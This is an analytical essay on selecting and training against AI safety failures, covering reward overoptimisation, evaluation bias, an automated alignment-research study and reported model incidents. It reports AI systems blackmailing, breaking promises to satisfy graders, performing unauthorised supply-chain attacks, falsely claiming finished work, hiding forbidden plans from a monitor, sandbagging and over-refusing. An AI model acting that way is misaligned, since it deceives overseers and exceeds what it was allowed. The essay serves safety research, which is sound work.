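In a classic experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers as a substitute for human judgement. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model to represent the true goal and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised answers to score highly on the smaller models. One method was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

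The gold score first rose and then fell, although the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and is back where it started at d = α ÷ β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for instance, the peak is at 2.5 and all of the gain has gone by 5. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results.

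Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. If a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and true quality is also normally distributed, then

expected gain in quality = gain in score × V ÷ (V + E),

where V is the variance of true quality and E is the variance of the noise. This fraction is never negative, so a higher score would always mean at least slightly better answers on average. Some other mechanism must have been at work, or noise with more extreme values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the size of the rarest errors is critical. When very large errors are common enough, further optimisation can harm the true goal as well as failing to help it.

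Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models, and the score they treated as the true goal came from an AI model. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites later work that found the same rise and fall in methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

Optimisation can make a safety measure less reliable. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) generated up to 256 answers to each of 714 harmful requests. A safety filter removed the answers it classified as unsafe, and a reward model chose the best of the rest. A separate classifier then checked the chosen answer. With one candidate per request, it classified 9.1% of the answers that passed the filter as unsafe. With 256 candidates, it classified 13.4% of the chosen answers as unsafe.

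The filter was as accurate as before, but the reward model often scored the unsafe answers that the filter missed above the safe ones, and a larger pool of candidates contained more of those answers. With a different reward model, the rate at 256 candidates was only 6.8%. A filter's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its safety when the output is chosen from many answers. If one answer in 1,000 is unsafe but passes the filter, and the reward model scores it above every safe answer, then choosing among 1,000 answers will return an unsafe one 63% of the time.

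Wachi and colleagues selected answers without training the model, and their final classifier also makes mistakes. Their results still show why a team should measure its judge's errors on the answers that optimisation favours, because the judge may make very few errors on typical answers.

### Selection by luck

Choosing the best of many results makes a method look better than it is, even without any change in behaviour. Suppose a team tests 150 training methods on 200 trials each, and all of them produce a true safe score of 0.40. The standard error of each measured score is then about 3.5 points, and the team will pick the method that got luckiest. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest score will on average be 2.65 standard errors too high, or about 9 points, so the team would report about 0.49 instead of 0.40.

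| Equally good methods tried | Expected overestimate, 200 trials each | Expected overestimate, 1,000 trials each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4 points | 2.4 points |
| 50 | 7.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 150 | 9.3 points | 4.1 points |
| 1,000 | 11.3 points | 5.0 points |

Retesting the winner removes the overestimate, which a larger first test would only reduce. If the team runs the winner on 200 new trials, the luck that helped it win does not affect the new score, which will be 0.40 on average, with the usual standard error of 3.5 points. The team should discard the old score, because averaging the two would keep half of the overestimate. It should also use new scenarios, since a method may have won because it happened to suit the old ones.

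The fresh test works only if the team doesn't use it to choose again. If the team ran ten equally good finalists on it and picked the best, the winning score would again be about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues avoided this by using a held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then measuring the chosen method with an audit that had played no part in the choice. They also acknowledge that the best score from about 150 methods in their main comparison is biased upwards. The figure of 9 points isn't an estimate of that bias, because their methods differed in quality and often built on one another.

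### Good behaviour for different reasons

A high score can also be accurate but a poor guide to what a model will do elsewhere. Training acts on a model's behaviour and only indirectly on its motives, so any motive that leads to rewarded behaviour can survive. Mallen and Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, based their 2025 behavioural selection model on this idea.

A model that admits its mistakes throughout training may do so because its developers want honesty, because it expects honesty to please the grader (the process that scores its answers), or because it wants to please the grader so that training leaves some other goal intact. All three motives earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour one over another. But they lead to different behaviour when the grader would reward a convincing lie, or when nobody is checking.

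Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish a model's attempts to please the grader from its attempts to do what the developer wants. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities training run that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's claimed the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

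A copy of an early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time if it had learned that it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%. Further training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought would earn a reward. Testing only the copy that expected a reward for honesty would have given the late version a safe score of 0.91.

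The released o3 went through safety training, so these rates don't describe it. The trend towards siding with the grader also varied between tests. But the experiment shows that a model may score well only while it expects good behaviour to be rewarded. More training on the same behaviour may then teach the model what graders reward in one more situation without changing its motive. A team should therefore include scenarios in which the wanted behaviour appears to earn the model less reward. Such scenarios are hard to build, because models sometimes recognise them as tests and give the answer they expect the evaluator to prefer.

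Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude on examples in which an AI avoided the harmful action reduced the failure rate only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Examples of the same action can therefore have very different effects, although this does not prove that the model adopted those reasons.

### Safeguards and their limits

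Training on several dissimilar tests makes it harder to improve the score without improving the behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that training on a single benchmark did not generalise. They combined three to five tests for each failure with a geometric mean. If a method closes 60% of the headroom on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero. The tests must measure different things. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found mostly weak correlations among nine safety benchmarks, but three jailbreak benchmarks agreed so closely that the researchers merged them into one score. Even dissimilar tests can share a weakness, such as a judge that favours long answers.

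A held-out test also keeps a team from choosing a method that scored well by luck, if the team uses the test only once. Chen and colleagues stored theirs where the AI agents couldn't reach it and never told the agents it existed. Such a test still covers only the failures its designers thought of, and a team can use it to reject a bad method but not to guide the search for a better one. If the team adjusts its training after seeing the result, it needs another held-out test.

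The final evaluation should use a different judge from the one used in training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained models on scores from either GPT-5 mini or Qwen 3 32B and used the other to evaluate the result. A model that had learned only one judge's quirks would lose its advantage under the other judge, unless both had the same quirks.

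People should label a new sample of answers after training, because a judge that was accurate on the old answers may not be accurate on the new ones. Suppose a model is sycophantic in 30% of trials and the judge misses 10% of these cases, so the measured rate is 27%. Training halves the true rate to 15%, but the remaining flattery is subtler and the judge now misses 60% of it. The measured rate therefore falls by more than three quarters, to 6%. A sample of 200 answers that the judge passed as safe would now contain about 19 sycophantic ones, compared with about eight before training. People labelling the sample might not find them all, because they also miss subtle flattery and sometimes like it.

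The team should also check that evaluation awareness has not risen, because an increase alone can improve a score. In their experiments with larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that raised it. A check based on what a model says about being tested can miss some of this awareness because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without mentioning them.

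### Should some behaviours stay out of training?

Some researchers use certain behaviours only for evaluation, not for training. The main reason, given by Kutasov and colleagues, is that training on scenarios like those in a test can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

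A failure that nobody trains against is likely to remain. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat, with almost no examples of an AI using tools to carry out tasks. Kutasov and colleagues think this gap is largely why the models misbehaved as agents. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials. A developer that left such a known failure in place to keep a test valid would be putting the test ahead of the people it is meant to protect.

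Under both arguments, a team can train against the underlying problem with material unlike the test. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on conversations in which it advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, whereas in the tests Claude faces the dilemma itself and has to act. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this advice improved the test scores as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests. Training on the advice also produced the best overall result on the broader audit.

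Training a model on documents about how AIs behave doesn't always work. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early experiments with documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs. Training on the documents about badly behaved AIs made a model behave worse in similar situations, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, the kind of document made little difference. Anthropic, by contrast, found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's principles lasted through later reinforcement learning. The companies used different models, documents and later training, so a team can't assume that either result will apply to its own model.

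Whether to train directly on a test also depends on how much the test is supposed to represent. Kutasov and colleagues consider this sensible for a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak, because the test covers nearly all of the problem. If a test samples a much broader failure, the team should keep its scenarios and close copies out of training.

A reserved test also becomes less useful over time. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but Haiku 4.5 was trained on similar scenarios, and later models' training data may have included online discussion of the test. More recent Anthropic work in new simulated workplaces found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. A team that relies on reserved tests therefore has to keep writing new ones.

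## How did one large study choose its target behaviours?

Few studies explain in detail why they targeted some behaviours and not others. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do so in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), which was later retitled to limit the claim to "well-characterized" failures. They wanted to know whether AI agents could do alignment research, so they needed failures that the agents could try to fix.

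For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model for up to 48 hours. Each method used one GPU for about 30 minutes of training. The agents were not allowed to use test data or copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitor read their code before each run. The table shows how much of the headroom the best method closed on the tests where the agents were trying to improve scores.

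| Failure | Behaviour | Model | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something it knows to be false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Following an instruction hidden in material it processes | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request inside a jailbreak | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
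| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or acting on personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently instead of signalling what it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
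| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

### Choosing the failures

The ten failures had to be widely studied and plausible in a deployed model. Neither condition requires evidence of harm. Tests probably exist for a widely studied failure, and a plausible one probably has a failure rate above zero in real use. The other factors in the risk formula, the probability and severity of harm, remain unknown.

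The evidence of harm varies widely among the ten behaviours. The evidence on sycophancy includes experiments on people, though the clearest effects come from advice about personal conflicts. Only one of the study's three sycophancy tests resembles that situation. It is based on the Reddit quarrels that Cheng and colleagues used. Two of the three tests for power seeking come from text-based games, so linking their results to harm outside the games requires a threat model.

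These conditions suited a study of automated research because it needed failures with usable tests. A developer deciding how to spend a safety budget would need stronger evidence of harm. Anthropic also acknowledges that the ten failures are narrower than those in real products, and that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

Choosing widely studied failures probably also made the targets easier to fix. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed one published approach. In two runs without internet access, the agents closed 29.4% of the headroom with a literature review and 20.7% without one. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the difference could be chance, but agents might well do worse on a failure nobody has written about.

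### Choosing the models and tests

After choosing the failures, Chen and colleagues looked for models that showed them. They accepted a model for a given failure only if every test of that failure met three conditions.

- The model's safe score was below 0.9, which left room for improvement.
- The score was above 0.05, because a score near zero may mean that the model lacks an ability the test requires.
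- The test had at least 25 scorable samples, with variants of one underlying scenario counted once.

The researchers chose the model with the most room to improve from those that qualified. A developer usually has to work in the opposite order, starting with a model and finding out which of its failures leave room for improvement. The study does not show how many of the ten behaviours would qualify for any one model. Choosing the lowest-scoring model also favours models that scored low by chance in the first test, which slightly exaggerates later gains unless researchers measure the baseline again.

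The minimum of 25 samples is low, because a score near 0.5 would then have a 95% margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The tests averaged about 200 samples, and with that many, the margin is 7 points.

Small tests cause a particular problem here because the agents' overall score was a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no gain. Suppose training raises the true value of one safe score from 0.50 to 0.55. Even if the baseline is known exactly, a test with 25 samples would show no gain about 31% of the time, and the method would score zero overall. With 200 samples, this would happen about 9% of the time.

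Chen and colleagues also read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate test. They accepted a test only if it met four further conditions.

| Condition | What they required |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | The answers marked as correct were accurate in the examples they read |
| Distinctness | The test differed from others for the same failure in its subject area, data source, scoring or form of interaction |
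| Behavioural validity | The responses showed the target behaviour, not confusion about the task |
| Running time | The test, or a faithful substitute for it, took no more than about 30 minutes |

Reading examples takes little effort and can reveal serious faults, but it can miss less common ones. Even if all 25 labels are correct, the error rate in the whole test could be as high as 11%. None of the four conditions requires the test to give the same result when repeated, so reliability received less attention than validity before the agents began work.

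The distinctness condition is also easy to meet, because one difference is enough. All three deception tests came from MASK, the honesty benchmark by Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, so a method could do well on all three by fitting something specific to MASK.

### Choosing the held-out tests

Each failure also had a held-out test that the agents never saw. It had to meet two rules:

1. It had to probe the same mechanism as the tests the agents were optimising.
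2. It had to come from a different distribution, with a new subject area or new scenarios.

The first rule exists because one failure can have several causes. A model may lie because it is under pressure or because someone has told it to lie, and a fix for one may not help with the other. A held-out test of lying on instruction would therefore be a poor measure of whether a fix for lying under pressure works in new situations. The rule also limits what a good result means, since less "deception" in this study means only less lying under pressure.

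The second rule allowed some held-out tests to differ from the optimised tests much more than others did. For prompt injection, the agents optimised for text-based tests, and the held-out test gave the model control of software tools. For hallucination, the held-out test used a different dataset, and for power seeking, it used other games from the same benchmark. Success in those games is weaker evidence of a general change than success with the tools, because the benchmark's games share a format and a scoring method.

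### Did the improvements generalise?

For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out test. Chen and colleagues also applied the methods selected for further testing to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted.

The researchers then used Petri, an open-source tool for auditing model behaviour. An AI auditor takes a description of a failure, invents a new scenario and talks to the model. In this study, the conversations lasted one, three or five turns. An AI judge scores the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. The selected methods made the models safer for almost every failure and conversation length.

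For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different points in the ranking, with 100 three-turn conversations for each method.

| Failure | Untrained model | Lowest-ranked method | 10th percentile | Middle of the ranking | Selected method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The best possible audit score is 1, so the selected method for prompt injection closed

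(8.7 − 2.1) ÷ (8.7 − 1) = 86%

of the headroom in the audit, similar to the 79% it closed on the benchmarks. For deception, the figures were only 28% in the audit and 82% on the benchmarks. The agents' reliance on MASK for all three deception tests may be one reason. The audit is also harsher, since the auditor tries to provoke a failure and the judge scores the worst moment.

The lowest-ranked deception method had improved slightly on the benchmarks but behaved significantly worse than the untrained model in the audit, so a small benchmark gain is not enough to show that a model has become safer. The selected, top-ranked methods did little or no better in the audit than those in the middle. Chen and colleagues suggest that there may have been nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, that the small models may have reached their limit, or that progress may have slowed. Four methods for each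 of two failures are too few to tell which explanation is right.

### Optimising a single benchmark

To find out whether using several tests mattered, Chen and colleagues had a team of agents optimise for just one prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark and 69.4% on the held-out test with software tools. But of two other benchmarks from the usual set, it closed only 2.0% of the headroom on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). If the held-out test had been the only other test, the method would have seemed to generalise very well.

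The researchers repeated the experiment for jailbreaks with three teams, each optimising a different benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks they hadn't seen was within 0.03 of zero on the 0-to-1 scale. Optimising one benchmark also encouraged unnecessary refusals. On HarmBench, methods that exceeded a separate limit on over-refusal achieved 80.1% of the possible improvement, compared with 28.6% for those that stayed within it.

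### How changeable is sycophancy?

Sycophancy had the lowest result of the ten, but results varied widely between its three tests. The best method closed 67.7% of the headroom on a test of feedback and 33.3% on the Reddit quarrels. The overall score of 26% is a geometric mean, which implies only about 8% on the third test, which uses factual questions. The ordinary average would be about 36%. The low score therefore reflects the small improvement on factual questions more than a general failure to change the behaviour.

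The result also depended on which training methods the agents could use. When Chen and colleagues restricted them to ordinary supervised fine-tuning with any permitted data, the best method closed only 4.5% of the gap. Letting the model also learn from the word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7%. With no restriction, the best result was 26.4%.

A single attempt can give a misleading picture of how hard a behaviour is to train against. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers for training ideas. The researchers could spend up to eight hours on each idea but couldn't revise it after seeing results. Among the ideas that passed the capability check, the best closed 12% of the headroom for sycophancy and 10% for jailbreaks. The agents reached 26% and 67% after many attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is an unfair comparison between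 people and AI, but a team that had tried only the human ideas might have wrongly concluded that jailbreaks were hard to train against.

### Larger models and an early version of Claude

Fixing one failure can make another worse, so Chen and colleagues also ran agents on two larger open models with a Petri audit of ten failures at once. This list included self-harm, child safety and emotional reliance, and shared only a few items with the original ten. The models already behaved almost perfectly on many of these, so a plain geometric mean would often have been zero. They used

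score = (k ÷ 10) × geometric mean of the headroom closed on the k failures that improved.

A method that closed 40% of the headroom on five failures and none on the others would score 0.5 × 40% = 20%. After a week, the best acceptable scores were 21.6% for GLM-4-32B and 38.7% for Qwen2.5-72B.

Limits on side effects kept the agents from selecting a model that looked much safer largely because it was less willing to help. One version of GLM-4-32B scored 48.0% but refused too many harmless requests. Over-refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections for that model.

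In the trial closest to a developer's real work, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, achieved 65% of the possible improvement on a Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72%.

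The two figures are close, but they don't show that 2,400 examples can replace nearly all of Anthropic's training. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that measured its success, and the study reports no held-out test for this trial. The score was also the best of more than 50 attempts, so it probably includes some luck. Anthropic describes the solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure, but that procedure has to address far more than the failures in one audit.

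### What the capability check missed

In the main experiments, methods also had to pass a check of general ability, which used 300 questions from MMLU (a test of general knowledge), 200 maths problems and 200 prompts that test whether a model follows instructions exactly. A method failed only if its 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's. The intervals are wide with so few questions, so a score could fall by roughly 11 to 13 points before the method failed.

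Several losses came close to that size. The selected method for reward hacking, the most successful of the ten, lowered the maths score by 10.0 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. If training had no effect and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance in only about 1 in 1,000 studies. The results aren't fully independent, because the study used the same 200 prompts and only five models, but some of the loss is probably real.

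Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check can rule out only a collapse in ability. Anthropic therefore overstates the result when it says in its summary that the fixes worked without degrading capabilities. A stricter check could have used the same 200 prompts. If two versions of a model disagree on 10% of prompts, a non-inferiority test of that size can rule out a drop of more than about 6 points.

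### Attempts to get a lucky score

Most of the 39 cheating attempts mentioned earlier resubmitted an unchanged method. Resubmitting can help only if the score varies between runs, so these attempts are also evidence that the score has limited reliability. A team could remove the incentive by averaging all the scores for a method instead of keeping the highest.

In ten attempts, agents made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight they disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one group. None of these attempts ranked in the top three for any failure. The final review of suspected cheating used Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. Anthropic thinks the review caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not reveal them.

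### Outside assessments

No independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026, although Anthropic has released the code. Press coverage has mostly been cautious about how far the results extend. Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* points out that the Opus 4.8 trial covers only the measured failures and does not show that agents can reproduce a commercial model's whole safety process. Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* compares the study with work co-authored by Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor, in which agents abandoned promising ideas too early. But that work concerned open-ended research, where agents have no fixed score to improve.

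*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation will leave AI-generated research with the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice. Chen and colleagues reply that their work is safer to automate because they test fixes with a benchmark instead of relying on fallible human judgement. This answers only part of the objection, since people still chose the benchmarks after reading roughly 25 examples from each. If a benchmark has a fault they missed, the agents may learn to exploit it.

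An earlier Anthropic experiment produced results that did not carry over to a production model. As reported in The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, nine Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. On small open models, their best method recovered 97% of the performance gap between the weak and strong models, compared with 23% for two human researchers. On Claude Sonnet 4, it improved performance by only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from inventing methods to designing tests that agents can optimise for without overfitting.

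## What should be done when the criteria conflict?

Chen and colleagues could pick a different model to suit each failure, but a developer about to release a particular model can't. Many candidate behaviours will meet only three of the four conditions, and the right response depends on which one they fail.

### Serious but hard to measure

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) uses an invented example to illustrate harm that builds up through repetition, although no single reply is clearly harmful. In the example, someone repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, but over many sessions the chatbot keeps endorsing the same account and learns which explanations the person accepts.

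Such harm is hard to measure for several reasons. A gradual loss of interest in other points of view leaves no record that an investigator can inspect, unlike a dangerous answer. Isolation or a personal crisis may be the reason someone turned to a chatbot rather than the result of using it. An average over all users can hide a group that is getting worse. Some changes are also good. Li and colleagues cite research in which people felt less lonely for a while after using AI companions.

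The best response is to build a better test. A team could start with a simulated user who returns for ten sessions, and measure whether the model challenges the user's account less often in the tenth session than in the first. This would show whether the model's behaviour drifts, but to link the drift to harm, the team would need a trial with real users over several weeks, like the one by Ibrahim and colleagues, perhaps with the chatbot's memory switched off for a random half of them. Until then, the team can track how often the model endorses a one-sided account in a single session, though a good score on that proxy is not evidence that months of use are safe.

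### Serious and measurable but almost never seen

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of trials without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. A team that relied on this test would see no room for improvement and stop training against the behaviour.

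The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite trend in a different test. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of simulated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway.

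Luck is unlikely to explain the gap between the two tests. If Astra's true rate on OpenAI's test had also been 29.2%, the chance of seeing no failures in 20 independent trials would have been about 1 in 1,000. The tests probably tempt the model in different ways. Astra's higher rate may also partly reflect skill, since a weaker model might attempt such an attack and fail. The institute ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model's awareness of the simulation could have affected the results.

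A team that sees no failures should keep testing with new scenarios, estimate tail risk where it can, and check that its test would catch the behaviour if someone planted it in a similar model, as Redwood Research suggests. If a single failure could do serious damage, the developer should also limit what the model can access, because monitoring may detect the failure too late. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

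### Easy to measure and change but weakly linked to harm

A team might want its model to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation. A judge can easily check for the recommendation, many replies probably lack one, and a little training would add it, but leaving it out often harms nobody. Forethought's *What should go in a model spec?* quotes Anthropic's warning that a model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the user might come to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

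The team should drop this target or narrow it to cases where the omission matters, such as a user who describes a plan for self-harm. The narrower target is much more strongly linked to harm but harder to measure, because the judge now has to recognise an emergency.

Tests of a model's stated values can have the same weakness. *Stated values, revealed habits* argues that early animal welfare benchmarks are probably invalid because they use toy dilemmas, and that researchers should test models in realistic conversations and agent tasks, even though this takes considerably more resources. A team could keep a quick toy-dilemma test to spot sudden changes, but shouldn't train on it.

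### Serious and frequent but hard to train away

AI agents sometimes misreport their own work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites figures showing that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of trials. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of this kind of behaviour. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user.

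Training agents not to overstep their limits is hard because developers also want them to persist. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness" (stopping before a task is complete) but worse at staying within its limits. Rewarding an agent for overcoming obstacles may also teach it to bypass those it should respect. Tests should therefore measure both stopping early and overstepping, just as they should measure both sycophancy and excessive disagreement.

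This doesn't prove that the behaviour resists all training. OpenAI planned to look for the cause and then use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, but the release alone doesn't show that it had solved the problem.

When training fails, the developer can restrict deployment by removing certain tools, making the agent ask permission before using an outside service or, most drastically, cancelling the release. If an agent oversteps in 2% of tasks and an approval step stops 90% of these attempts, the rate falls to 0.2%, as it would if training removed 90% of the failures. However, users may approve requests without reading them, and an approval step doesn't make the agent's reports more accurate.

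### Thresholds and weighted scores

A team with many candidates needs a rule for combining the conditions. It can set a minimum threshold for each condition and reject any candidate that misses one. Or it can weight each condition and add up the weighted ratings, so that a strength in one offsets a weakness in another. The table compares three invented candidates, rated from 0 to 10. The last column uses a weight of 40% for the harm link and 20% for each of the other conditions.

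| Candidate behaviour | Harm link | Reliability | Headroom | Changeability | Score with equal weights | Score with more weight on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not recommending a professional | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7.25 | 6.2 |
| Claiming to have finished unfinished work | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Encouraging dependence over many months | 9 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5.75 | 6.4 |

If the threshold is 4 for every condition, only false claims about finished work pass. If the conditions are weighted equally, the missing recommendation ranks first. If harm is given more weight, encouraging dependence ranks first and false claims about finished work rank last.

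The weighted score has a basic flaw as a way to choose training targets, because it lets other strengths make up for a missing link to harm or a very unreliable test. Training away a harmless behaviour prevents no harm, however reliable the test or easy the training.

Thresholds can be arbitrary too. If encouraging dependence scored 4 for reliability instead of 3, it would pass, and it would rank first among the passing candidates if the team ordered them by harm. Yet ratings like these are seldom accurate to one point. Thresholds are still the better choice for selecting training targets, provided that serious behaviours that fail one go on to further research, monitoring or restrictions instead of being dropped.

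OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a real rule of this kind, though for dangerous capabilities, not behaviours. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible causal path to severe harm.
- Evaluations can closely track the potential for that harm.
- The harm would be severe.
- The outcome was not already possible without advanced AI.
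- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

The framework also has "Research Categories" for capabilities that fail these criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in an evaluation than in real conditions. If OpenAI can't overcome this, it falls back on assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model can do, which lets it respond to the risk before it can measure the risk well.

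OpenAI did not give persuasion even this lesser status. It had tracked persuasion in an earlier version of the framework but decided that it did not fit the new criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi accepts that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society but objects that this doesn't excuse OpenAI from dealing with it. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own framework. OpenAI's criteria may change again, because it said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023 (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*).

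### Does measurability draw effort away from the gravest risks?

Any rule that requires good measurement favours harms that are easy to count. Yu and colleagues found that most safety benchmarks already cover only risks their designers defined in advance. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that risk methods from the insurance industry work well for harms with a monetary cost but can miss harms that arise when several risks interact.

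*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, gives a deeper reason for concern. The paper is about using AI agents for alignment research, but its argument also applies to choosing targets.

1. Researchers working on capabilities can train a model, measure the result and try again. Nobody can safely put a very powerful AI in a position to cause serious harm and see what it does.
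2. Alignment researchers therefore have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal about the AI's alignment.
3. That judgement is a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", one with no clear criteria for success and on which people make systematic mistakes.
4. In most fields, later results expose such mistakes. Here, the mistake may become apparent only after a developer has released a dangerous system.

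Adding more tests helps less than it seems to, because the tests may share a flaw. Suppose ten tests each miss a scheming model half the time. The chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 1,000 if their errors are independent, but 1 in 2 if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption and fail together.

Supporters of behaviour evaluations reply that a shortage of good measurements is a reason to invest in them. Developers have commercial reasons to measure capabilities, but fewer to measure behaviour that sets their interests against those of users, such as keeping people engaged at the expense of their well-being. Work by outsiders is therefore likely to fill a gap. Published comparisons can also put pressure on companies, since none wants to be known for the most sycophantic model. The tools are also improving. Anthropic, for example, released Bloom with results for four behaviours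 in 16 models.

Supporters also argue that serious misbehaviour develops from smaller habits that researchers can measure. On this view, a model becomes extremely manipulative because training has rewarded it for many minor manipulations. Anthropic's experiment in which reward hacking led to sabotage offers some support, although it showed only that this can happen.

The disagreement depends largely on whether a dangerous model would show early signs. If it would, better behaviour tests are a sensible response even to the most serious risks. But if a scheming model behaved well whenever it might be observed, more tests of the same kind would not expose it. *When can we trust model evaluations?* argues that evaluating alignment will probably require understanding how a model works internally as well as testing what it does.

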